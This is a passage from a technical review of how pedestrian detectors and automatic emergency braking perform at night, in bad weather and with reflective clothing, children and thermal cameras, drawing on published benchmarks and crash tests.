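Buses and trucks explain most of the difference between the last two columns. At night, YOLO11m lost 78% of its score on buses and 91% on trucks, but 22% on cars. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks among 2,908 objects, but each class makes up a quarter of the average. These 79 vehicles therefore account for nearly three quarters of YOLO11m's overall night loss. For person detectors, a better summary of the study is a loss of 35% to 49% at night and about a quarter in rain.

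These percentages are changes in mAP50, not in the share of people found. Faster R-CNN missed 41% of the people in the clear images, 44% in snow, 47% in fog, 52% in rain and 61% at night. Miss rates depend on the score threshold, so the rise of 20 percentage points from day to night is more informative than either figure alone. Many of the people the detector missed by day were probably small or partly hidden.

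Mahin and colleagues also calculate a Weather Robustness Index, which is the average mAP50 over the four ACDC conditions divided by the mAP50 in clear weather. Faster R-CNN has the highest index, at 0.80, and DETR has the lowest, at 0.69. The YOLO models score between 0.73 and 0.75.

A buyer could easily misread this index. Faster R-CNN keeps the largest share of its score but starts from a lower one, and its mAP50 for people at night is 0.31, compared with 0.42 for YOLO11m. The index also gives fog the same weight as night, although the average over the four classes hardly fell in fog. For people alone, all five detectors have an index between 0.77 and 0.82, so it gives little reason to prefer any of them.

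### Confidence scores that stay accurate while people go missing

The same study measured calibration, the agreement between confidence scores and the share of detections that are correct. It sorts the reported boxes into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its boxes that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes:

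ECE = sum over bins of (share of boxes in the bin × |share correct − average score|)

An ECE of 0.02 means that confidence scores differ from the share of detections that are correct by two percentage points on average. For the three YOLO models, ECE was between 0.016 and 0.021 in clear weather and slightly lower in every adverse condition, including night. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.26 at night and 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

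The YOLO results give only limited support to the threshold rule of Taylor and colleagues, which needs scores that behave like real probabilities, because ECE covers only the boxes that a detector reports. If a detector reports ten boxes with a score of 0.8 and eight are correct, its ECE is zero whether the images contain eight people or 800. YOLOv8n's calibration error fell at night even though its mAP50 for people fell by 42%. A system that monitored only the scores of its own boxes would have had little evidence of that drop.

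### Was it the weather?

The loss that Mahin and colleagues attribute solely to the change in conditions may partly reflect differences in camera, country and annotation between BDD100K and ACDC. Hasan and colleagues found that a change of dataset alone can more than double a pedestrian detector's miss rate. Earlier exposure to bad weather does not complicate the comparison, because none of the detectors was trained on bad-weather images.

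The study's fog results suggest that the clear and fog images differed in more than weather. Faster R-CNN's mAP50 for buses rose from 0.51 on clear American images to 0.58 in fog, and for trucks from 0.48 to 0.61. Fog does not make trucks easier to see, so the trucks in the fog images were probably closer or less hidden than those in the clear ones. The published drops do not show these gains because the formula counts any improvement as zero. For people, the change of dataset could have made the measured loss either larger or smaller than the loss due to weather.

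ACDC includes clear-weather pictures of the same places as its bad-weather ones, which could serve as a control. If researchers drew boxes around people in these pictures by the same rules and tested the five detectors on them, the drop from clear BDD100K to clear ACDC would measure the effect of changing datasets. Any further drop on the bad-weather pictures would come mostly from weather and light.

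The fog result is also uncertain because the images show only 238 people, of whom Faster R-CNN found about 126. Sampling error alone gives its miss rate a margin of roughly six percentage points either way, about as large as the measured rise in fog. The true margin is wider if several of those people appear in similar frames from the same drive. The night images show 829 people and the rise is 20 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Each detector was also trained only once, with one random seed, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that copies of a network trained with different seeds can perform quite differently in new conditions. Differences of a few points between detectors are therefore weak evidence that one is more reliable.

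There is good evidence of a large loss at night. Taylor and colleagues' night tests support this, although they covered all kinds of road objects, not just people. The evidence for the fog result is much weaker, and a second dataset gives a very different result.

### Weather that the detector has already seen

*XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,010 real images of traffic in seven conditions, with 42,924 bounding boxes, about a quarter of them around people. Half of the images show flooding, and another fifth show tornadoes or wildfires. Only 306 images show fog, and night is not one of the conditions.

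Unlike Mahin and colleagues, they trained on the same kinds of weather that they tested on. The results for one detector, YOLO11m, over all six classes of object, still vary widely:

| Condition | mAP50 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 69% | 58% |
| Heavy rain | 60% | 62% |
| Flooding | 43% | 44% |
| Snow | 38% | 32% |
| Haze, sand or dust | 30% | 35% |
| Fog | 23% | 22% |
| Wildfire | 18% | 15% |

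The dataset has no clear-weather images, so these figures are not drops from a baseline. The paper also gives no separate results for people.

In fog, YOLO11m found 22% of the objects in XWOD, whereas the detectors in the BDD100K-to-ACDC study hardly lost anything on average. Denser fog could explain the difference, as the contrast table above shows, and so could a shortage of examples, since only about 3% of XWOD's images show fog. Small objects can't explain it, because objects fill a larger part of the picture in XWOD's fog images than in its rain images. The fog score is also uncertain because the test set holds about a quarter of XWOD's images, which means perhaps 70 fog images and almost no bicycles or motorcycles, two of the six classes.

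The annotators drew boxes only around objects they could confidently recognise and left out heavily obscured silhouettes. The objects YOLO11m missed in fog were therefore visible enough for a person to recognise in the same image, so better training could probably have prevented much of that loss without a better camera. The published recall also overstates safety, because it leaves out anyone the fog hid completely.

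Newer detectors did not achieve a higher mAP50. Chen and colleagues trained three generations of YOLO in five sizes each. The best mAP50 was 54.7% for YOLOv8 (2023), 53.8% for YOLO11 and 54.0% for YOLO26 (2026). On the stricter average over several overlap requirements, YOLO26 led YOLOv8 by half a point. The medium size beat the largest in two of the three generations.

They conclude that varied data matter more than larger models. That may be right, but 6,206 training images are few for a large network, so the experiment doesn't rule out that larger models would help with more data. Differences of a point or two could also come from the random seed.

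The paper reports that detectors trained on XWOD scored higher than the published baselines on three other datasets. On RTTS, a set of hazy Chinese street scenes, they reached an mAP50 of 63.0%, compared with 40.4% for the baseline. On DAWN, which has pictures of four kinds of bad weather from the web, they reached 59.9%, compared with 32.8%. On WEDGE, whose images come from an image generator, they reached 61.1%, compared with 45.4%.

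Other groups produced those baselines with different detectors, training data and test procedures, and Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not controlled. The WEDGE baseline, for example, used Faster R-CNN, while the new result used YOLOv8. Isolating XWOD's contribution would require training the same detector once on clear images and once on XWOD, then testing both versions on DAWN. Chen and colleagues also propose a harder test, in which a detector is trained on six kinds of weather and tested on the seventh, but they give no results for it.

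### Simulated weather

Simulated weather can allow a controlled comparison, which real collections usually don't. If the distance to every pixel is known, a program can apply the fog formula to a clear street scene to show it at several visibilities. The people, camera and boxes stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the simulated fog. Michaelis and colleagues had the same kind of control when they tested artificially corrupted photographs, so the loss they measured on street scenes, two thirds of the score on average, can't be due to a change of city.

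But the fog formula leaves out lit headlamps and their halos, water on the lens, and the hoods and umbrellas people use in the rain. Michaelis and colleagues' average also covers noise, blur and compression, so it doesn't estimate the loss from any real weather condition. Their simulated fog reduced detection less than a few noisy pixels did, while real fog was among the worst conditions in XWOD.

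Training on simulated weather has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained only on synthetic images transferred imperfectly to real bad weather. They expect such detectors to do poorly on real floods and wildfires, but haven't tested this. They did test detectors trained on real images on generated ones, but a good score on that test doesn't show that generated images could replace real ones.

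### How much can training on one domain recover?

Some researchers try to reduce these losses without using images of bad weather. In single-domain generalisation, they train a detector on only one domain, such as clear days, and it has to work in others. A typical method randomly changes the colours and textures of the training images, or changes the network's internal features, so that the detector relies less on how a clear day looks.

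Published methods for reducing these losses usually gain a few points of mAP. In the BDD100K-to-ACDC study, YOLO11m's average mAP50 fell from 68 to 32 points at night, and its score for people fell from 64 to 42. A gain of four points would recover about a ninth of the average loss and less than a fifth of the loss for people. Michaelis and colleagues restyled the training images as paintings, which recovered 5 of the 24 points lost on corrupted street scenes.

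These gains are useful, but they are too small to justify using a detector at night based on its daytime score. Training on real night images is the more obvious remedy if developers can get them, though it can't restore detail that noise has destroyed. Retraining the five detectors on night images and testing them again on ACDC would show how much of the loss comes from destroyed detail.

### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

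A car's emergency braking system may combine a camera with radar, and it has many frames in which to detect a person, so a miss in one image doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. Losses in mAP are therefore a poor direct measure of how many people a car would hit, and crash records are a better one.

*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. American insurers fund the institute. The institute's Jessica Cicchino examined nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020, and adjusted for headlight quality and drivers' age and sex. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes.

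The light conditions and speed limit were known for about 650 of the crashes. In these, pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. It would be most useful on these unlit roads, since more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen there at night, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

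Speed may also be part of the reason, because the system had no effect on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, and many unlit roads are fast roads. The unlit crashes are also only some of the 650, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Track tests can separate the effect of lighting from that of speed. In *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,894 runs with 212 cars from model years 2018 to 2023. For each run they calculated a brake threat number, which compares the braking needed to avoid the dummy with the braking the car can deliver. A value below 1 means the car can still avoid the dummy. The average system could do so at closing speeds up to 67 km/h by day, but only up to 49 km/h at night with low beams. With high beams, the night result matched the daytime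 one.

The dummy and the track were the same, so light matters. But both limits are below 80 km/h, which suggests that the crash record on fast, dark roads would be poor even with better lamps. High beams would help most on slower unlit roads.

Results also vary widely between cars. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h). With low beams, no street lighting and a dummy in black, a Subaru Forester stopped in time, a Mazda CX-5 lost 30% of its speed and a Honda CR-V did not slow. Reflective clothing changed the results, not always for the better. IIHS still said these systems had a negligible effect on crash risk on dark roads, but its crash study covers cars only up to model year 2020, and some newer ones may well do better.

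Radar is unaffected by darkness, but having it doesn't guarantee good detection at night. In an earlier IIHS test of eight small SUVs, the one that used only radar did as well in the dark as by day, but its daytime result was the worst of the eight. The two best in the dark combined radar with a camera. Three others with the same combination did no better than the two that had only cameras.

### Braking in rain and fog

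ADAC, the German motoring club, tested six new cars in 2026 in a hall that produces real rain and fog. Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?* reports that each car drove at 30 km/h towards a dummy that was crossing its path at 5 km/h and, in other runs, towards a parked car with its rear lights on. The engineers ran each scenario three times, or twice if the first two results agreed.

| Car | Sensors | Score |
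|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | camera and radar | 92% |
| Nio EL6 | camera, radar and lidar | 88% |
| Tesla Model Y | cameras | 78% |
| Subaru Impreza | stereo cameras | 77% |
| VW T-Roc | camera and radar | 65% |
| BYD Seal | not given | 38% |

The scores combine results for the pedestrian dummy and the parked car, so they are not detection rates for people, and two or three runs are too few to estimate how often a car would fail. No car passed every scenario. In dense fog, most did not respond to the dummy. The Mercedes did, but in light fog with rain it once began to brake for the dummy and then stopped braking for no apparent reason. Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes* reports that the Nio reacted too little or not at all once visibility fell below 20 metres, even though it had the most kinds of sensor. Fog droplets reflect lidar's laser pulses.

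A car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in about five metres. For 20 metres' visibility, the fog formula gives 22% of the contrast remaining at ten metres and nearly half at five. If the hall's fog was close to that density, a camera would still have recorded some of the pedestrian's outline in time to brake. The Mercedes's result also shows that stopping was possible. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, by 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies, likewise reports that many cars could not reliably detect the pedestrian in dense fog.

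The cars also differed in whether they warned the driver. The Subaru warned that visibility was too poor and switched its system off, which ADAC considered exemplary. The BYD hardly reacted in heavy rain and dense fog and gave no warning, so its driver would have assumed that the system was working. To give such a warning, a car must recognise the conditions. When Chen and colleagues had four large commercial AI models classify street images into seven kinds of weather, the models were right only 72% to 76% of the time.

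### Snow on the road

Crash data on snow are harder to interpret. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, linked records of 98 million American vehicles to police crash reports in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). It found that cars with automatic emergency braking were overrepresented among cars that rear-ended another vehicle on wintry roads. The analysis does not measure how well the systems work, and it could not determine whether they were switched on.

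Even with a perfect detector, cars would crash more often on snow because their tyres have less grip. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in 12 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. It needs 32 metres at 3 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for snow. If the detector first finds a pedestrian 20 metres away, the car can stop in time only on the dry road. Both cases count as successes in a detection rate, so the distance at which a detector first finds someone matters too.

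## How do clothing and appearance change whether a person is detected?

Because pedestrians differ in clothing, height and posture, a car may brake for one and not for another in the same place, light and weather. IIHS, ADAC and the American motoring federation AAA have each tested how production cars respond at night to pedestrians in different clothing. The evidence on children, skin tone and posture comes from studies that ran detectors on street images.

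### Reflective strips on arms and legs

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so a driver sitting just above the headlamps sees it glow. IIHS included such clothing in its test of three 2023 cars at 25 mph (40 km/h). An adult-sized dummy crossed the car's path in one of four outfits: black, white, a retroreflective jacket over black trousers, or the black outfit with retroreflective strips on its limbs and joints, similar to those on road workers' clothing. The crossing was either unlit or lit at 10 or 20 lux. The US government recommends 20 lux.

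The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. With low beams, they lost the following share of their speed on average:

| Car | Added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
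| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one. In that run, the dummy wore the strips, and the car still slowed by more than 80%.

The cleanest comparison is between black clothing with and without reflective strips, because only the strips changed. At 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for the dummy in plain black but didn't slow at all when the dummy wore strips. Too little light can't explain this, since the strips reflect more light back to the car. More street lighting didn't always help either, as the Honda slowed less for the white outfit at 20 lux than at 10. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs.

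The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-best rating, in IIHS's night-time test. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating did not measure how the car would respond to a road worker.

### Better braking at night, with mixed effects of clothing

AAA tested newer cars in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It chose recent versions of four models that had all failed its night test in 2019. They drove at 40 km/h with low beams on an unlit track, and an adult dummy crossed at 5 km/h. The high-visibility outfit was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, made to an American standard for road workers. The table gives the number of night runs in which each car avoided the dummy:

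| Car | 2019 model, ordinary clothing | 2024 or 2025 model, ordinary clothing | 2024 or 2025 model, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The improvement since 2019 is large, as none of the older cars even gave a warning. But the four cars behind the new average of 60% ranged from one success in five runs to five in five, so testing four others could have given a very different figure.

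High-visibility clothing hardly changed the total, because the Honda got worse while the Chevrolet and the Tesla got better. When the dummy wore ordinary clothing, the Honda reacted in three of five runs, once too late to avoid a collision. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, the Honda gave no warning, did not brake and hit it at full speed in all five runs. Five runs with each outfit are too few to rule out chance. If clothing made no difference and the three reactions were spread at random over the ten runs, all three would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs one time in twelve. IIHS's results with another Honda make an effect of clothing more plausible.

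The Chevrolet warned the driver earlier on average when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, at about 14 metres instead of 11. But in the two runs with the earliest warnings, at 16 and 18 metres, the car did not brake until it was about 6 metres from the dummy, and it hit the dummy both times.

By day, the high-visibility outfit did not increase collisions. The Honda, Toyota and Chevrolet avoided the dummy in every run, whatever it wore. The Tesla avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing in three of five runs, but it didn't apply its automatic brakes in those runs. It gave a warning, the test driver released the accelerator, and regenerative braking slowed the car at 0.2 g. At that rate a car needs more than 30 metres to stop from 40 km/h, and the warnings came at 24 to 27 metres. The dummy had therefore probably walked clear of the car, by 14 to 22 centimetres. AAA's count of avoided collisions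 includes such near misses, so it doesn't measure how often automatic braking succeeded.

### Workwear and a child with a satchel

In October 2026 ADAC published a night test of a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When the dummy wore standard reflective workwear, which builders, paramedics and police officers use, almost all the cars failed to recognise it or reacted much too late. All six recognised a child dummy in dark clothing, but almost all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school satchel.

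The Mercedes was the only car to recognise a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. With the adult in workwear, however, it warned too late or braked only partly and could not fully prevent a collision, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*.

For each car and scenario, ADAC's engineers first found the highest speed at which the car could still avoid a dummy without reflective clothing, and used that speed as the baseline. Each car therefore serves as its own control, which makes it easier to separate the effect of clothing from the general weakness of the car's system at night, but also means that the results can't be used to rank the cars.

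In a test at the limit, a small delay can determine whether the car hits the dummy. Suppose a car brakes at 1 g from 40 km/h and stops just short of the dummy. If it starts braking a tenth of a second later, it travels another 1.1 metres before braking and hits the dummy at about 17 km/h. A failure could therefore reflect a small delay, although ADAC describes the reactions as absent or much too late, which suggests a larger effect. All six cars stopped for the adult in a vest, so testing at the limit did not by itself make them fail. The release does not give the speeds or numbers of runs that would show how large the effect was.

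The result can't be attributed to reflective material alone, because the child dummy with reflective material also had a satchel, which changes its outline. The child dummy in dark clothing apparently had none.

The three organisations tested 13 cars in total, using different outfits and test procedures. The Tesla Model 3 avoided AAA's adult dummy in high-visibility clothing in every night run, while the Model Y failed with ADAC's child dummy in reflective clothing. These results don't conflict, because the car, the dummy, the clothing and the scenario all differed. Dummies' movements also vary less than people's, and a real road worker may be bending over or standing still. The tests are good evidence that some recent cars have this problem, but they don't show what share of cars on the road do.

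### Why might reflective clothing hurt detection?

None of the three tests established the cause. David Kidd, who ran the IIHS study, notes that reflective strips on moving joints help drivers recognise the movement as a person's, and suspects that the same strips confused the cars' sensors. ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems, according to dpa-AFX's *Stichprobe* (2026). Work trousers have such strips, and the clothing of a child on a bicycle may too.

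One possible explanation is that headlamps make the reflective strips so bright that the camera records them as white bars and the body between them as almost black, which breaks up the person's outline. The remaining pattern may resemble reflective posts and signs, which a car must not brake for. If the training images contain few people dressed this way at night, the detector has had little chance to learn the difference. This would be a case of covariate shift.

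Some results are consistent with low reflective strips being the cause. The cars ADAC tested coped with a person in a vest but mostly not with one in full workwear. In IIHS's tests, reflective strips on the limbs impaired the Mazda's performance more than a reflective jacket did. However, the Honda CR-V did not slow for the jacket either, even though that outfit had plain black trousers, and three of the four cars AAA tested had no trouble attributable to reflective trousers. The cause may well differ between cars.

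ADAC thinks the fault lies more in how the software classifies road users than in the hardware, and that a software update could fix it in many cases. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* adds that some of the six cars used only cameras and others combined a camera with radar, so the problem isn't confined to one type of sensor. The Mercedes's success with the child shows that recognition is possible, but other cars might need more than new software to match it. Engineers could find out by recording the camera images and the detector's scores while moving the same strips from the dummy's legs to its chest. If the person is clear in the image but gets a low score, the software is at fault. If the strips have washed out the image, the camera or its exposure control needs work too.

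### Is it still worth wearing?

ADAC advises people, especially children, to keep wearing reflective clothing. It judges that the benefit of being visible to drivers far outweighs the risk from an emergency braking system that reacts late or not at all.

The advice to wear high-visibility clothing is sensible. In a dangerous encounter, a collision requires both the driver and the automatic system to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a collision is the product of their probabilities. In AAA's night tests, the Honda's system failed in three of five runs with ordinary clothing and in all five with high-visibility clothing. With that car, high-visibility clothing lowers a pedestrian's risk of being hit if it reduces the driver's failures by more than 40%. With cars that lack pedestrian braking, any reduction in the driver's failures lowers the risk.

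The overall effect of reflective clothing on safety could be different for a car that always stops for people in dark clothing and never for people in reflective clothing. Few systems are likely to detect people in dark clothing that reliably at night. IIHS found no reduction in crashes on unlit roads from automatic braking in cars up to model year 2020, so reflective clothing could not have reduced the protection from these systems by much. Failing to recognise people in reflective clothing will matter more as automatic braking at night improves.

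### Children

The most detailed audit of differences between groups of people is by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Annotators labelled people by apparent age and gender, and for the American images there were already labels for skin tone. The audit covers people at least 50 pixels tall who were hardly hidden. The average miss rates were:

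| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Across all images, the detectors missed 23.8% of adults and 43.9% of children. Every detector missed a larger share of children than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The gap persisted in better detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, about five times the adult rate, while PRNet, the weakest detector, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children.

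The images show 19,524 adults but only 591 children. For a single detector, this makes the children's miss rate uncertain by about four percentage points either way, far less than the average gap of 20 points between children and adults. Results from the smaller subsets are less reliable. Li and colleagues report that three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rain, but the average gap was no smaller in rain (21.6 points) than in dry weather (21.3 points). The children's miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 children, too few for a significance test to detect anything but a very large gap.

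Size probably accounts for part of the difference. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres appears the same height in an image as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. If height in the image were the only problem, a detector in a car travelling at 50 km/h would find the child about ten metres, or 0.7 seconds, later than the adult, and a sharper camera would help. If detectors also do worse because their training images include too few children, developers need to add more. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the two explanations, but the audit does not include that comparison.

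*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found bias in the same direction in older methods. Children had higher miss rates than adults with 82% of the methods, including all of the best 24. The average gap was 0.04, apparently meaning four percentage points. The paper suggests that, besides size, the gap may arise because street images contain few children, as many are at school during working hours, and because children move in more varied ways, such as running, playing or bending down.

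### Gender and skin tone

Neither audit found a significant overall difference between women and men. At night, however, the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed women more often than men, by 3.4 percentage points, and the gap was significant for six of them. The data do not show why. Clothing is one possible reason, but the annotators did not record it.

The evidence on skin tone is disputed. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors had 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Li and colleagues found nearly equal average miss rates, 30.2% for lighter-skinned people and 29.7% for darker-skinned people. Three of their detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Precision and miss rate measure different kinds of error, so the two results need not contradict each other.

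The audit does not settle the question. Only 789 people in it had darker skin, and judging by the reported percentages, only about 120 of them appeared at night. The comparison may also exclude many of the people a detector is most likely to miss. The American images contain 6,483 people with an age label but only 3,513 with a skin-tone label, possibly because annotators could not tell the skin tone of people who were far away or poorly lit.

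The choice of detector affected the miss rate much more than skin tone did. The four general detectors missed 5% to 8% of light-skinned people in these images, and the four specialised ones missed 43% to 61%.

No one seems to have published a replication of the age or skin-tone results with newer detectors in 2025 or 2026. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' 2025 audit is much larger, but it sorts people by posture and which parts of the body are hidden.

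### Posture, wheelchairs and loads

That audit found more misses among people seen from the side, people with straight elbows and people standing with their legs together. The side view matters most for safety, since someone crossing in front of a car usually appears in profile.

Detectors missed more people when the lower body was hidden than when the head was hidden. At a threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate rose by about 32 percentage points when the left ankle was hidden, 22 points when the left hip was hidden and 4 points when the left eye was hidden. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose less, by about 9 points for the ankle. These figures do not isolate the effect of a single joint, because a parked car that hides someone's ankle often hides the knees as well.

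The result gives some reason to worry about wheelchair users, whose legs are bent and partly hidden by the chair. Detectors with preset box shapes for standing people may also struggle with a seated person's proportions. But neither audit measured miss rates for wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left out disability because annotators could not identify it consistently in images from car cameras.

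The evidence on people carrying things is also indirect. Detectors missed people with bent elbows less often than people with straight arms, and bent elbows often mean that someone is holding a phone, carrying a bag or pushing a cart. A large box or a sack on the shoulders could still cause misses by hiding the body or changing its outline. To measure this, researchers would need to label what each person is carrying, since people with the same elbow angle may be carrying very different loads.

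## How reliable is body heat as a sign of a person?

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, so they work without street lamps or headlights. But a detector can find a person in a thermal image only if the person's outer surface looks warmer or colder than the background. This difference, called thermal contrast, depends on clothing, weather, season and time of day, and it can fall to zero even for someone standing in the open.

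### What a thermal camera measures

All surfaces emit infrared radiation, and warmer ones emit more. Near room temperature, the emission is strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, roughly 20 times that of visible light. Thermal cameras used to find people usually record the band from about 8 to 14 micrometres. Each pixel is typically a microbolometer, an element whose electrical resistance changes as the radiation warms it.

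The power that a surface emits per square metre is

M = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity ε is close to 1 for skin, cloth and soil and much lower for bare metal. With ε = 1, a surface at 300 K, or 27 °C, emits 459 watts per square metre. For each degree of warming, this rises by

dM/dT = 4σT³ ≈ 6.1 W/m² per kelvin

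A person whose clothes are 10 K warmer than the wall behind them emits about 61 W/m² more than the wall, a difference of 13%. If the clothes are only 0.27 K warmer, the difference is 1.7 W/m², or 0.4%. The camera receives only the part within its band, roughly two fifths.

The formula does not include visible light, so darkness has no direct effect. Sunlight still matters because it heats walls, roads and rocks. Surfaces with low emissivity also reflect heat from their surroundings, so they can look warmer or colder than they are. According to *The MONET dataset* (2023), which presents thermal drone images of rural scenes, an object's appearance also varies with air temperature and humidity. Water vapour and droplets absorb some of the radiation on its way to the camera, so contrast shrinks with distance, much as it does for visible light in fog.

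Thermal cameras also have to recalibrate from time to time. *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026), which is about drone navigation, reports that the image may freeze for 250 to 1,000 milliseconds during recalibration. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 to 14 metres in that time.

### How warm does a clothed person look?

A person's core stays near 37 °C, but the camera records the outside of their clothes. In a simple model, heat flows from the skin through the clothing and then through a thin layer of air around it. The surface of the clothing is then warmer than the air by

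(skin temperature − air temperature) × r_air ÷ (r_clothes + r_air)

where r_air and r_clothes are the thermal resistances of the two layers. Suppose the skin is at 33 °C. With plausible resistances, the model gives:

| Conditions | r_clothes (m²K/W) | r_air (m²K/W) | Clothing warmer than air by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C, calm, thick coat | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8 K |
| 0 °C, windy, thick coat | 0.30 | 0.03 | 3 K |
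| 25 °C, calm, shirt | 0.08 | 0.10 | 4 K |
| 33 °C, calm, shirt | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 K |

The model leaves out sweat, exercise and sunlight on the clothes, but it shows that a good coat makes a person harder to find because it keeps the heat in.

The background is often not at air temperature either. On a sunny afternoon with the air at 30 °C, asphalt may reach 50 °C, while the modelled temperature of a person's shirt is about 32 °C. The shirt is 18 K colder than the road, so the person appears dark on a bright background. As the asphalt cools in the evening, it passes through 32 °C, and for a while the shirt and the road emit about the same amount of infrared radiation. Researchers call this thermal crossover.

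After a contrast reversal, the person's outline is still in the image, and a detector can learn to recognise it if the training set contains such images. During a complete crossover, the clothed parts of the body have no outline and training cannot restore it, though bare skin may still stand out.

The best figures on crossover come from a study of drone detection, not person detection. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) found that a YOLOv8 detector missed 38% of drones without crossover and 65% of those with it. Crossover affected more than half of the drones in the dataset. Some of the difference may be due to other difficulties that coincided with crossover, such as small size or a cluttered background. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) gives reversal and crossover as reasons that software for labelling thermal images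 of landscapes did worse at other times.

### A contrast of a quarter of a degree

In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (October 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured the temperature contrast between people and their surroundings in FLIR ADAS, a collection of thermal driving images from a camera maker. For each annotated person, they took the average temperature inside the box and subtracted the average in a narrow frame around it. Ignoring the sign, the median contrast was 0.27 °C. Only 10.5% of people had a contrast of 0.5 °C or more, and none reached 5 °C.

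Typical cameras of this kind can resolve differences of 0.02 to 0.1 °C, so they can register a contrast of 0.27 °C. The uneven background is a greater problem. Temperatures in the frame around a person typically had a standard deviation of 0.39 °C, which is more than the median contrast. A rule that reported every patch slightly warmer than its surroundings would therefore often report pavement and wall, so a detector has to use shape as well.

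The figure of 0.27 °C is surprisingly low, and I-beam-like precision in the second decimal should not hide that.

The clothing model predicts a contrast of several degrees in most weather. Part of the gap between this and the measured contrast arises because a box around a person also contains background, at its corners and between the legs. If the person fills half of the box, the background halves the measured contrast, which is not enough to explain a drop to a tenth. Zhang and colleagues also do not show how they converted the camera's raw readings to degrees, and an error there would scale every temperature in the study. Because it would scale the contrast and the background's variation by the same factor, the ratio between them, about 0.7, is more trustworthy than either number.

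### Automatic gain control

Many thermal cameras show only where each point lies between the coldest and the warmest in view, not its actual temperature. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these from cameras that measure absolute temperature, which are much more expensive. The cheaper kind is good enough for most surveillance and can show more detail when a scene has nearly the same temperature throughout.

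To make the image, the camera squeezes its readings into 256 brightness levels and adjusts the conversion from frame to frame. This is automatic gain control. In its simplest form,

brightness = 255 × (T − T_coldest) ÷ (T_warmest − T_coldest)

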